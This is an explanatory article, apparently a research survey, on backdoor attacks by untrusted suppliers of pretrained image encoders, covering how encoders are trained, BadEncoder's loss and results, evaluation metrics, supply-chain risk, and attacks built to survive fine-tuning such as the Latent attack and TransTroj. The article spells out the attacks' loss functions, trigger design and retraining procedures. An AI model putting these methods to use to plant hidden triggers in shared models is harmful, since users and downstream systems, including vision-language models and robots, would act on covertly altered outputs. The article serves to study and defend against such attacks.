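# Malicious pretrained image encoders released by untrusted providers

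## Pretrained image encoders and the supplier's opportunity

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. The individual numbers mean little on their own, but the distance between embeddings is useful because a good encoder gives two photographs of dogs similar embeddings and gives a dog and a lorry very different ones. An organisation trains the encoder once on a very large collection of images, and other people then reuse it for tasks its trainers may never have thought of, such as sorting wildlife photographs, reading chest X-rays or passing pictures to a chatbot. The encoder is called "pretrained" because the part of training that takes the most computation is finished before users receive it.

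Those users mostly take the encoder on trust. They download it from a public site, or they pay a company to run it and return the embeddings. Either way, somebody else has set its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does. Whoever set them could have made the encoder give any picture with a small mark in its corner the embedding of, say, a stop sign. A system built on the encoder would then tend to answer "stop sign" whenever the mark appears, and would work normally the rest of the time. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) was one of the first papers to demonstrate such an attack on encoders trained without labels. Other researchers have since worked on making, detecting and cleaning malicious encoders.

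### How an encoder is made

Ordinary image training needs people to label what each picture shows. Self-supervised training avoids that expense by taking its training signal from the images themselves. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes SimCLR, which is still among the easiest of these methods to follow. It takes a batch of N images and makes two altered views of each by cropping at random, distorting the colours and blurring, which gives 2N pictures. The encoder turns each picture into an embedding, and a small extra network (the projection head) turns the embedding into a shorter vector. Training then adjusts the weights so that the vectors for two views of the same image point in nearly the same direction, and away from the vectors for the 2(N − 1) pictures made from the other images.

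Write s(i, j) for the cosine similarity of vectors i and j, which is 1 when they point the same way. For a view i and its partner j, the loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over every picture k in the batch other than i, and τ is a constant, the "temperature", that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. If the partner is far more similar to i than anything else in the batch, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0.

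The choice of alterations matters because two crops of one photograph usually share a palette, so with cropping alone a network can match them by colour and learn little else. Distorting the colours prevents this. After training, Chen and colleagues discarded the projection head and kept the encoder. A linear classifier trained on its embeddings reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. This matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known network, trained with all the labels.

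OpenAI's CLIP uses captions in place of altered views. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text pairings, of which only N are correct. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N correct pairings and lowers it for the other N² − N. With their batch size of 32,768, each step includes more than a billion incorrect pairings. The trained encoders place images and text in a shared space, where a photograph lies close to its description.

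Newer encoders follow the same two approaches at larger scale. At Meta, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues trained DINOv3, an encoder with 6.7 billion weights, without captions (*DINOv3*, 2025). Most of its training images came from a pool of about 17 billion that Meta gathered from public Instagram posts, and one curated part of the collection alone holds 1.689 billion. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues also report that SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, which were trained with captions, learned from more than 40 billion image-text pairs. *TIPSv2* (2026) introduces another family of encoders and compares it with CLIP and these three, so they are a fair picture of the current field.

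Very few organisations can pretrain a large image encoder. OpenAI's largest CLIP vision transformer took 12 days to train on 256 GPUs, or around 74,000 GPU-hours. Adapting a finished encoder takes far less computation. In *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a project on camera-trap photographs of British wildlife, a full training run with the ready-made encoder DINOv2 took about 44 minutes and 3.8 GB of GPU memory, excluding the pretraining its developers had already done. A user who declined to rely on a supplier would therefore usually have to do without a good encoder.

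### Three ways of using one

The approach that takes the least computation is to leave the encoder's weights unchanged and train a small classifier on its embeddings. An encoder used this way is called a frozen encoder, and the user's task is called the downstream task. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), the frozen 7-billion-weight DINOv3 turned each chest X-ray into 4,096 numbers, and the researchers trained only a classifier of about 2.1 million weights on top. They therefore set roughly one weight in three thousand and left the rest as the supplier had delivered them. Customers of a service that sells embeddings without releasing the encoder's weights normally have no other option.

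A user with more data and hardware may instead fine-tune the entire network on the new task, which changes all of the encoder's weights. Whether this removes something a supplier planted depends on the attack. Many users take a middle course, retraining some layers and freezing the rest. Frozen use and fine-tuning are both common. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025), a study of robot control, tests both, along with training from scratch.

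Zero-shot classification requires no training by the user, but it needs a text encoder, so it works with CLIP and its relatives and not with SimCLR. The user writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a stop sign" and "a photo of a yield sign". The text encoder embeds each sentence and the image encoder embeds the picture. The predicted class is the one whose sentence embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's embedding. CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. Radford and colleagues found it weak on specialised material, including German traffic signs and lymph-node tumours, so a user would still want to train a classifier for such material.

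### Backdoors and how to measure them

Backdoors in neural networks are older than any of these encoders. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. A dishonest trainer can supply a network that performs well on everything the user is likely to check but misbehaves on inputs with some secret property. The hidden behaviour is called the backdoor, and the secret property is the trigger. Their best-known example was a detector for American road signs, which read 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the trigger, a yellow square, was stuck on them. Speed-limit signs were the target class, meaning the answer the attacker wants. The detector's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on images without a trigger, averaged 89.3% against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector, and no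 user would reject a network over so small a difference. The attack also worked on a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note on it.

Unlike that detector, an encoder has no built-in classes. It outputs embeddings, and the class "stop sign" exists only in a downstream classifier that the user has yet to train. So the attacker has to steer the embeddings of triggered images towards the embedding of a genuine stop sign, as Jia and colleagues do. If the user's classifier recognises the genuine sign, it will probably classify the triggered images as stop signs too.

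Attacks are usually scored by attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images classified as the target class when the trigger is added. Taken alone, ASR can be very misleading. In one experiment, the downstream task was reading house numbers from street photographs (the SVHN dataset), the target class was the digit one, and the ASR was 99.14%. But a classifier built on the clean encoder already answered "one" for 37.53% of the same triggered images. The researchers attribute this to the dataset, in which ones are the most common digit. The clean classifier was also right on only 58.50% of ordinary test images, so it made many errors that could fall on the target class. On STL10, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes, the clean classifier chose the target class for 10.38% of triggered images, about what guessing would give, and the attack raised this to 99.73%. Both attacks clearly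 worked, but an ASR of 40% would be a substantial effect on STL10 and almost none on SVHN.

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem differently, with a stricter measure called the "flip" rate. Ordinary attack success rate (ASR) includes images that already belong to the target class, so a perfect classifier that ignores the trigger still gets an ASR equal to that class's share of the test set. The flip rate includes only images from other classes, and counts a success only when the classifier gives a non-target answer without the trigger and the target answer with it. The two scores can differ widely. In a test of Latent, an older attack, on tissue images classified as tumour or no tumour, with "no tumour" as the target, the ASR was 57.02% and the flip rate was 1.89%.

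In a two-class task, every mistake on a non-target image lands on the target class, so a patch that merely covers something important will produce flips even without a backdoor. Running the triggered images through a clean classifier reveals this problem, which the flip rate alone does not. Neither correction fully replaces the other, so a careful experiment would report both.

### Who the supplier might be

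Jia and colleagues describe two attackers. One is the organisation that trained the encoder and plants a backdoor before sharing it. The other is a third party who obtains a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it, for example on GitHub. The original trainer still has the pretraining images, while the third party may have to find substitutes. Both start from a clean encoder, and neither needs access to the user's data or influence over the user's training. They note that the attack can only affect people who get an encoder from an untrustworthy source.

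Users commonly get encoders from a third party, although a cautious user would go to the original trainer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main public model hub. In the year to August 2025, three groups that repackage other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. A converted copy of a CLIP encoder was among that year's ten most downloaded models. Downloads are only a rough proxy for use, and nothing in these figures suggests that anyone tampered with the models.

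Users do not always check the models they download. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found a model in the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular source of trained networks, whose published checksum did not match its file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. They suspected that a harmless update had caused it. Even a matching checksum only proves that the file is the one the publisher meant to send, so it does not protect users when the publisher is the attacker.

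A supplier provides a model's architecture as well as its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes attacks hidden in the architecture, in the operations the model performs. An attacker who edits only the weights, by contrast, leaves the architecture unchanged, so a user who inspects the structure of the downloaded file finds nothing unusual.

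### Editing weights and poisoning data

An outsider can also backdoor an encoder through data poisoning, by posting doctored pictures on the web and waiting for an honest trainer to collect them. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) got this to work in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* with doctored images making up 0.5% of the training set. Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis studied the same method for CLIP-style training at about the same time. Unlike a malicious supplier, the poisoner does not control the training and cannot be sure that the trainer will collect the pictures at all.

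A malicious supplier has a much easier job. The supplier chooses what the training rewards, can measure the backdoor on the finished encoder, and can start again if the backdoor is too weak or too conspicuous, all before anyone else has a copy. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists malicious training samples and modified weights as separate routes. The two differ in who controls the training, since a dishonest trainer may well use triggered images too, as the road-sign attack did. This difference matters for defence because an honest trainer who fears poisoned data can at least try to screen it, while someone who has downloaded a malicious encoder usually has no access to the training images. Screening them would also be pointless if the supplier put the backdoor in after training.

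### How far one encoder reaches

One altered encoder can affect many systems, not only classifiers, because they all start from the same embeddings. Most vision-language models, which are language models that accept images, use an encoder to process those images. *Penguin-VL* (2026) describes starting from CLIP or SigLIP as the prevailing practice, though it argues for a different approach. OpenVLA, a model for controlling robots, combines the outputs of two encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

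*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, slightly overstates the danger when it says that a single compromised encoder spreads its backdoor to all downstream tasks. In *BadEncoder*, the attacker picks the tasks and target classes beforehand. On an unrelated task, a triggered image would still get the embedding of a stop sign, but the attacker would not control the resulting prediction. Jin and colleagues also warn that one encoder can carry malicious behaviour into many models, but they don't claim that their own attack works on arbitrary unrelated tasks.

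Several kinds of evidence bear on how real this danger is, and they deserve different amounts of trust. Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments in which researchers play the attacker on standard datasets. These experiments show what is possible under the stated conditions, but reveal little about how often such attacks happen in practice. Tests of defences against attacks are harder to interpret, because a defence that stops every known attack may fail against a new one designed with that defence in mind. Mathematical results do not become outdated in this way, but they hold only as far as their assumptions do. Only observation of the hubs and services through which users get encoders can show whether malicious ones are in circulation.

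## How BadEncoder alters an encoder's weights

In BadEncoder, an attack by Jia and colleagues, the attacker retrains a clean encoder until pictures containing a trigger, such as a white square in the corner, get nearly the same embedding as a reference image. The reference image is an ordinary example of the target class, such as a photograph of a truck if the class is trucks, and anyone could find one on the internet. The attacker needs at least one reference image and a set of unlabelled pictures to train on, called the shadow data.

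The attacker has to give marked pictures a truck's embedding while leaving all the other embeddings alone. Giving every picture a truck's embedding would make the encoder work badly, and a user who noticed would look for another one. The attacker therefore minimises a single loss with three terms, one that creates the backdoor and two that keep the other embeddings close to their original values.

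### The three loss terms

Write f for the clean encoder and f′ for the altered copy. Let r be the reference image, x a picture from the shadow data, and x ⊕ e the same picture with the trigger e pasted onto it. As in SimCLR, s stands for cosine similarity. With one reference image, the three terms are

L0 = −(average over x of s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(r)))

L1 = −s(f′(r), f(r))

L2 = −(average over x of s(f′(x), f(x)))

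and the attacker looks for the weights of f′ that minimise

L = L0 + λ1·L1 + λ2·L2

where λ1 and λ2 are constants that set how much L1 and L2 count. Both are 1 by default. The minus signs are there because training pushes a loss down, while the attacker wants all these similarities to go up.

Minimizing L0 makes the embeddings of triggered pictures similar to the reference image's embedding. The altered encoder produces both, so L0 is equally low wherever in the embedding space they match. L1 keeps that location near the reference image's original embedding. L2 likewise keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to their original ones, so that the encoder still works normally when there is no trigger. An attacker with several targets gives each one its own trigger and averages L0 and L1 over all the reference images.

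L2, which ties each clean picture to its original embedding, is stricter than some users' tasks require. If the altered encoder applied the same rotation to every embedding, a user who trained a new classifier would not notice, because the classifier would learn from the rotated embeddings. Zero-shot classification would break, however, because the text encoder's embeddings would not be rotated. Jia and colleagues chose L2 with this case in mind.

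### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers. The clean encoder places the reference image, a truck, at (1, 0), and an ordinary picture, say of a horse, at (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Pasting a white square onto the horse makes little difference to a clean encoder, so the triggered horse starts at (0, 1) as well. With λ1 and λ2 both at 1, the loss takes these values in four situations:

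| Situation | Triggered horse | Reference truck | Clean horse | L0 | L1 | L2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The attack succeeds | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| The truck moves instead | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Everything becomes a truck | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

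A cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so −3 is the lowest total possible, and only the successful attack reaches it.

When the truck moves to (0, 1), it matches the triggered horse perfectly, so L0 is −1. L2 is also −1 because the clean horse has not moved. This doesn't help the attacker, because the triggered horse still has a horse's embedding and a classifier will still label it a horse. If the loss consisted only of L0 and L2, it would be −2 both here and after a successful attack, so training would not favor either outcome. L1 is 0 when the truck has moved and −1 when it has stayed put. Adding it makes the total loss −2 here, the same as leaving the encoder unchanged, and −3 after a successful attack.

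Without L2, the encoder could give every picture the truck's embedding, which would fully satisfy L0 and L1 but make the encoder useless. If L0 were dropped instead, the clean encoder would already minimize the remaining loss, so training would not change its weights.

### The retraining procedure

The attacker copies the clean encoder's weights and trains the copy by gradient descent. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of shadow pictures, makes a triggered version of each, computes L, and moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers L. The original encoder stays unchanged because L1 and L2 need its embeddings for comparison. In the main experiments, Jia and colleagues used 50,000 shadow pictures in batches of 256 and went through them 200 times, or about 39,000 steps.

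BadEncoder froze the encoder's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network using statistics gathered during training. Batches full of white squares could otherwise have shifted those statistics. It also altered the reference image at random each time the new encoder processed it for L1, which should keep the encoder's output stable for a small range of similar pictures and not just one exact photograph.

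Training the clean encoder took 1,000 passes over its training images, and the attack added 200 more. In one test, 100 attack passes were enough to reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.79%.

### Results on small encoders

For most of their experiments, Jia and colleagues trained the clean encoders themselves. They used SimCLR to train ResNet18, a fairly small network, on either CIFAR10 or STL10, two collections of animal and vehicle photographs. CIFAR10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and the researchers shrank the STL10 pictures to the same size. The trigger was a white 10-by-10-pixel square in the bottom right corner. It covered about a tenth of the picture, so anyone who looked at a triggered image would see it.

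The BadEncoder experiments simulated a user by training a small classifier, with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, on the frozen encoder's embeddings. The tasks were to classify German traffic signs in 43 categories (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN), and images from whichever of CIFAR10 and STL10 the encoder had not been trained on. Each task had its own altered encoder, with one target class and one reference image. The target classes were the priority sign in GTSRB, the digit one in SVHN, the truck in STL10 and the aeroplane in CIFAR10.

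| Encoder trained on | Task | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, altered encoder | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 1.67% | 95.04% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% | 55.35% | 65.59% |
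| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 12.30% | 98.51% | 86.77% | 86.55% |

The attack success rate was at least 95% in every case. The embeddings of triggered test images were much closer to the reference image's embedding under the altered encoder than under the clean one, as the loss was designed to achieve. All of these figures come from reference images that the user's classifier recognised correctly, and the attack depends heavily on that.

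The SVHN results are harder to interpret because the clean classifier already labeled many triggered pictures "one". With the CIFAR10 encoder, the clean classifier gave 62.47% of triggered pictures a different label, and after the attack only 0.86% got a different label. Even if all of that 0.86% came from the 62.47%, the attack changed the label to "one" for at least 98.6% of the pictures that didn't already have it. The same calculation gives at least 95.6% for the STL10 encoder.

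BadEncoder did little harm to clean accuracy, even on tasks that the attacker had not targeted. In the 12 of Jia and colleagues' 18 comparisons that did not involve SVHN, accuracy rose or fell by at most 0.71 points. In the six that did, it rose by between 8.5 and 10.8 points, even when the attacker's target was a different task. They suspect that SVHN is a noisy dataset, with stray digits beside the one to be read, and that the extra training happened to improve the encoder's embeddings for it, but they did not test this explanation. The gain is a side effect, since none of the three loss terms favours better embeddings for digits, and it is unlikely to make a user suspicious.

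The BadEncoder paper also compares its attack with the Latent Backdoor Attack, an older method that plants a backdoor in a complete classifier and relies on users adapting that classifier to a related task. The older method's attack success rate ranged from 0.19% to 24.16% on the three tasks, against about 99% for BadEncoder. On SVHN, its rate was below the 37.53% that a clean encoder gives. The test put the older attack at a disadvantage, because it normally needs many labelled pictures from the target class as well as from the others, and here it had only BadEncoder's single reference image for the target class. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the benefit of needing less data than of how the two attacks would compare if the attacker had plenty.

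### How much one run can establish

Jia and colleagues report one figure for each setting, with no measure of how much it would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure. The nearest thing to repeated runs is a set of 15 variations on the STL10 test, each changing one choice, such as the length of training or the size of the classifier. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 99.6% or above in 13 of them and was 97.76% and 93.96% in the other two, so the high rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

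Accuracy with the clean encoder alone ranged from 73.41% to 77.39%, depending on how the researchers trained the encoder and the classifier. A user therefore usually could not tell whether an attack or ordinary training choices had caused a half-point loss in accuracy.

The BadEncoder paper includes no similar variations for the other tasks or for the lower figures in the loss-term experiments, so a figure like 59% is less reliable than one like 99%.

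### Removing one loss term at a time

Jia and colleagues tested whether all three loss terms were necessary by repeating the STL10 attack with each one removed in turn. Without L0, which pulls triggered images towards the reference image, the attack success rate was 9.48%, about the same as with the clean encoder. This is expected, because the remaining terms don't involve triggered images.

Removing L1, which keeps the reference image in place, gave an ASR of 59.15% and barely changed clean accuracy (75.85%). The failure in the worked example can therefore occur in training but is not inevitable. It may have been only partial because the shadow data were CIFAR10 images, which include thousands of trucks. L2 kept all of those trucks near their old embeddings, so the encoder could move the reference truck far away only by treating it differently from every other truck. If so, L1 would matter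 more for a target class that the shadow data lack, such as a traffic sign, but the researchers ran this experiment only on STL10.

Without L2, clean accuracy fell from 76.14% to 50.08%, which any user would notice. The ASR also fell, to 9.09%, even though L2 is meant to hide the attack rather than carry it out. Jia and colleagues explain that the classifier built on the damaged encoder misclassified the reference image. Triggered images might still have resembled the reference truck, but the classifier no longer labelled such images "truck". Preserving the encoder therefore helps the backdoor work, since the attack relies on the user's classifier to recognise the target class.

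The exact values of λ1 and λ2 matter less than including the terms at all, though both must exceed some minimum. The ASR stayed stable with λ1 as high as 10 but began to fall once λ2 exceeded roughly 1. The BadEncoder paper attributes this difference to L2 covering tens of thousands of shadow images while L1 covers one reference image. L2 also conflicts with L0 more directly. A triggered image and its clean original are identical outside the trigger square, but L0 moves the triggered image to a new embedding while L2 keeps the clean one's embedding unchanged. Increasing λ2 therefore makes the two embeddings harder to separate.

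### Which triggers work

The trigger could sometimes be smaller than the default 10 by 10 pixels, depending on the encoder and the task. With the encoder trained on CIFAR10, a 3 by 3 square was enough for a high ASR on house numbers and a 5 by 5 square was enough on STL10, but traffic signs needed the full 10 by 10. With the encoder trained on STL10, 3 by 3 was enough for traffic signs too. The trigger did not have to be white either. In the STL10 test, a square with a random pattern gave an ASR of 100%, slightly higher than the white one.

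Jia and colleagues call such squares physically realisable, but in these experiments they added the square to the same corner of every image file. A sticker on a real road sign would appear at different sizes and positions in the camera's view, as the Post-it note did in the older *BadNets* test. Their results don't show how well BadEncoder would work under those conditions.

Invisible triggers were much harder to make work. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, replaced BadEncoder's square with three subtle changes to the whole picture, including a slight warping and a photographic filter. All three had worked well against classifiers trained with labels, but they were less effective in BadEncoder. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to SimCLR-style training, which already makes embeddings insensitive to cropping, blurring and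 colour changes. A trigger that resembles one of these changes will therefore tend to leave the embedding unchanged.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the encoder cannot distinguish the triggered horse from the clean one, so both always have the same embedding. L0 pulls that embedding towards the truck and L2 pulls it back. The lowest total loss is then about −2.60, well short of −3. It occurs when the horse and the truck have each turned 30 degrees towards the other, leaving 30 degrees between them. Each of the three similarities is then cos 30°, or about 0.87. This is a poor result for the attacker, because the trigger makes no difference and both pictures' embeddings have moved away from their original positions.

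Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that if an encoder gives exactly the same embedding to all altered versions of a picture, nobody can backdoor it with a trigger that is one of those alterations. No real encoder is that consistent, and an attacker who edits the weights could make it less consistent still. The theorem therefore explains why such triggers are difficult to use, but it doesn't rule them out in practice.

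The INACTIVE attack keeps BadEncoder's loss for the encoder but also trains the trigger. It searches for a change to the picture that people can barely see and that differs in colour from the alterations used in pretraining. Its average attack success rate was 99.09%. Jia and colleagues had mentioned optimising BadEncoder's trigger together with the encoder, but left it for later because the plain square already worked. The attack doesn't need a visible square, so users cannot count on spotting the trigger by eye.

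### Google's ImageNet encoder and larger pictures

Because users are unlikely to download an encoder trained on only 50,000 tiny images, Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on one that Google had trained on ImageNet and released to the public. It takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The shadow data were a random 1% of ImageNet's training images, about 12,800. The researchers again went through them 200 times, this time in batches of 16, so the attack processed about as many images as two passes over all of ImageNet. The white square was 50 pixels on each side and covered about 5% of the image, a smaller share than before.

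| Task | ASR, clean encoder | ASR, altered encoder | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 5.47% | 98.93% | 76.53% | 78.42% |
| STL10 | 10.24% | 99.99% | 95.66% | 95.68% |
| SVHN | 32.28% | 99.93% | 72.55% | 73.77% |

The attack worked at least as well as on the small encoders, and accuracy did not fall on any of the three tasks. Accuracy on SVHN rose by only 1.22 points, so the jump of about ten points seems to have been specific to the small encoders. Jia and colleagues had similar success with OpenAI's CLIP.

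This is the best evidence in their work that a third party could add a backdoor to a well-known public encoder and republish it. It is less complete as a test of large images. The traffic signs and house numbers were 32 by 32 pixel images that the researchers had enlarged to fit the encoder, and the STL10 photographs were originally 96 by 96. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so sharp photographs would give the encoder much more to respond to than these test images did.

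A more recent test used larger photographs and got a weaker result. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) used BadEncoder to test their detector of triggered images. They applied the attack to a ResNet18 they had trained with SimSiam, a relative of SimCLR, and tested it on 224-by-224-pixel photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. With a 50-by-50-pixel patch, the ASR was 84.1% and clean accuracy was 62.0%.

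The backdoor is still serious, since random guessing among 100 categories would choose the target about 1% of the time. But roughly one triggered picture in six gets some other answer, compared with at most one in twenty in the original experiments. Larger photographs may not be the cause, because Chen and colleagues also used a different pretraining method, a different patch and a simpler, linear classifier, and had no particular reason to tune the attack. DRUPE, a later attack that builds on BadEncoder, reached a 99.8% success rate in the same set-up, so a nearly perfect backdoor was possible under those conditions. Chen and colleagues give no accuracy for the unaltered encoder, so their results don't establish whether BadEncoder was as unobtrusive on larger photographs as on small ones.

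New tests like this one matter more than the number of papers mentioning BadEncoder might suggest. Jia and colleagues made their code public, and other researchers often use the attack as a standard example but don't always rerun it. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025), for instance, reports experiments on downloadable ResNet18 and ResNet50 encoders that already contained the BadEncoder backdoor. Such experiments provide evidence about defences, but they add no independent evidence that the attack works reliably on encoders it hasn't been tried on before.

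### The classifier on top

The user's choices had little effect on the attack if they concerned only the classifier. In the STL10 test, Jia and colleagues varied how long they trained the classifier, how many units it had, and its learning rate, which is the size of each training step. The ASR stayed at 99.6% or above except when they made the learning rate ten times larger. It then fell to 93.96%, while clean accuracy was about the same as before (76.66%). A user could easily pick that learning rate by chance, and the attacker would still control the classifier almost completely.

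This robustness is expected, because the classifier receives only embeddings, and the altered encoder produces nearly the same embeddings for triggered pictures and trucks. But this reasoning assumes that the user leaves the encoder frozen, as in all of these experiments. If the user fine-tunes the encoder too, their training loss has no L0 or other term to keep the embeddings of triggered pictures close to the truck's.

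## Experiments in which the user retrains the encoder

BadEncoder's high success rates all come from tests with a frozen encoder. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) tested the attack on a user who fine-tunes the whole network. With an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and STL10 as the user's task, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.8% to 12.7% after a single pass through the user's training images. A clean encoder gave 10.38% on this task in the original BadEncoder experiments, so almost nothing remained of the backdoor. The user had fine-tuned the encoder in the usual way to adapt it to the task, without trying to remove the backdoor.

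Researchers have since designed attacks that are meant to survive this kind of training, and some of them do.

### Why fine-tuning tends to erase a backdoor

None of the user's images contain the trigger, so the training does nothing to preserve the backdoor. If the weights that respond to the trigger also help to process ordinary pictures, they change to suit the new task, and the response to the trigger weakens. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting when a network loses something it learned earlier because later training does not maintain it.

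*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, which means it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A larger learning rate removes the backdoor sooner. A model with a single weight w illustrates this kind of result. Suppose that w* is the best value of w for the user's task and that the loss is (μ/2)(w − w*)², where μ sets how steep the loss is. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to w* by 1 − ημ. If ημ is 0.01, less than 1% of the distance remains after 500 steps, whatever value the attacker gave the weight.

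A real network's loss has a more complicated shape than a single bowl. Some weights may not affect the loss on the user's images, so μ is 0 for them and training leaves them where the attacker set them. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes units that activate on the trigger but not on clean images. Training on clean images barely changes these units because inactive units get almost no gradient. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports a similar problem with four attacks. Between the backdoored weights and the fine-tuned ones, the loss on clean images fell steadily, but the backdoor kept working. Moving the weights further from their starting point helped remove it.

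How much of a backdoor survives depends on how much the user's training changes the weights the backdoor relies on. This may be why Sha and colleagues found ordinary fine-tuning less reliable at removing backdoors from complete classifiers when users retrain them on the original training data. Such a classifier already fits those images, so further training changes its weights little. Adapting an encoder to a new task usually changes the weights more.

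### Hiding the backdoor in frozen layers

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) presented the Latent Backdoor Attack in *Regula Sub-rosa*, two years before BadEncoder. They put the backdoor in layers they expected users to leave unchanged. The attack targets people who download a trained classifier, replace its final layer and retrain only the last layer or two. This was standard advice at the time. For example, tutorials from Google and Facebook recommended retraining only the final layer.

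Suppose an attacker wants future face-recognition systems to mistake strangers for a certain politician. The attacker collects photographs of the politician and temporarily retrains the network on a task that includes that person. The attacker then searches for a trigger pattern that makes one of the inner layers respond to any face much as it responds to the politician's, and adjusts the weights up to that layer to make the match closer. Finally, the attacker restores the network's original list of classes, which does not include the politician, and publishes the network with advice on which layers to freeze.

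A user who follows this advice and adds the politician as a class makes the backdoor work. The layers that the user retrains receive nearly the same input for an image of a stranger with the trigger as for an image of the politician, so they will tend to give both the same label however the user trains them.

With at most 50 images of the target, the attack success rate was 96.6% on handwritten digits and 100% on American traffic signs, faces and irises. Clean accuracy fell noticeably only on faces, from 97.4% to 91.8%. The success rate was also 100% when Yao and colleagues used their own smartphone photographs of stop signs as the target images.

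They then tested what happens when users ignore the advice. In a 16-layer face-recognition network with the backdoor in the fourteenth layer, the ASR fell to 0% if the user retrained any earlier layer. Jin and colleagues cite this result as a fall from 99% to 0% when the user retrains every layer, but retraining a single earlier layer was enough. In their own tests, the Latent attack also failed against a fully fine-tuned ResNet50. Its ASR was 2.26% on RESISC, a collection of aerial and satellite scenes in 45 classes, about what guessing would give.

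Retraining every layer is the safest choice for a user who does not know where the backdoor is. However, Yao and colleagues found that clean accuracy dropped as they retrained more layers on the same amount of data, because the network began to overfit. A user with few images therefore has a good reason to follow the attacker's advice and retrain fewer layers.

The Latent attack's poor results in the earlier comparison with BadEncoder were probably not due only to having a single image of the target class. In Yao and colleagues' own tests with one target image, its average ASR was 46.6% on digits, 70.1% on traffic signs, 78.6% on irises and 92.4% on faces, well above any ASR it reached in that comparison. Jia and colleagues attribute BadEncoder's advantage to its altering the encoder directly, whereas the Latent attack alters a classifier built on the encoder. Giving the Latent attack five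 times as many images from the other classes raised its ASR by about 24 points on house numbers, but by only 5.5 points on German traffic signs and 3.1 points on STL10.

### TransTroj: a trigger that resembles the target

A white square shares no features with trucks, so retraining on a user's photographs of trucks does nothing to preserve the link between them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, reasoned that a trigger with some of the target's features would last longer. The user's training has to keep the encoder good at recognising trucks, and this might also preserve its response to a trigger that it encodes much like a truck. Their attack, TransTroj, therefore chooses the trigger before changing any weights.

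The attacker downloads ten reference images of the target class and averages their embeddings. Keeping the clean encoder's weights fixed, the attacker searches for a pattern that moves the embeddings of all sorts of pictures towards this average. The pattern covers the whole picture and changes each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker then trains the encoder to bring the embeddings of pictures with the pattern even closer to the average, while keeping those of clean pictures near their original values.

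Wang and colleagues define a condition for each stage. In the notation used for BadEncoder, where f is the clean encoder and f′ the altered one, let y be a clean picture of the target class. The triggered picture x ⊕ e and y are "pre-indistinguishable" if

s(f(x ⊕ e), f(y)) > ε1

and "post-indistinguishable" if

s(f′(x ⊕ e), f′(y)) > ε2

where ε1 and ε2 are thresholds. The two conditions differ only in the encoder, and "indistinguishable" means no more than that the similarity exceeds the threshold.

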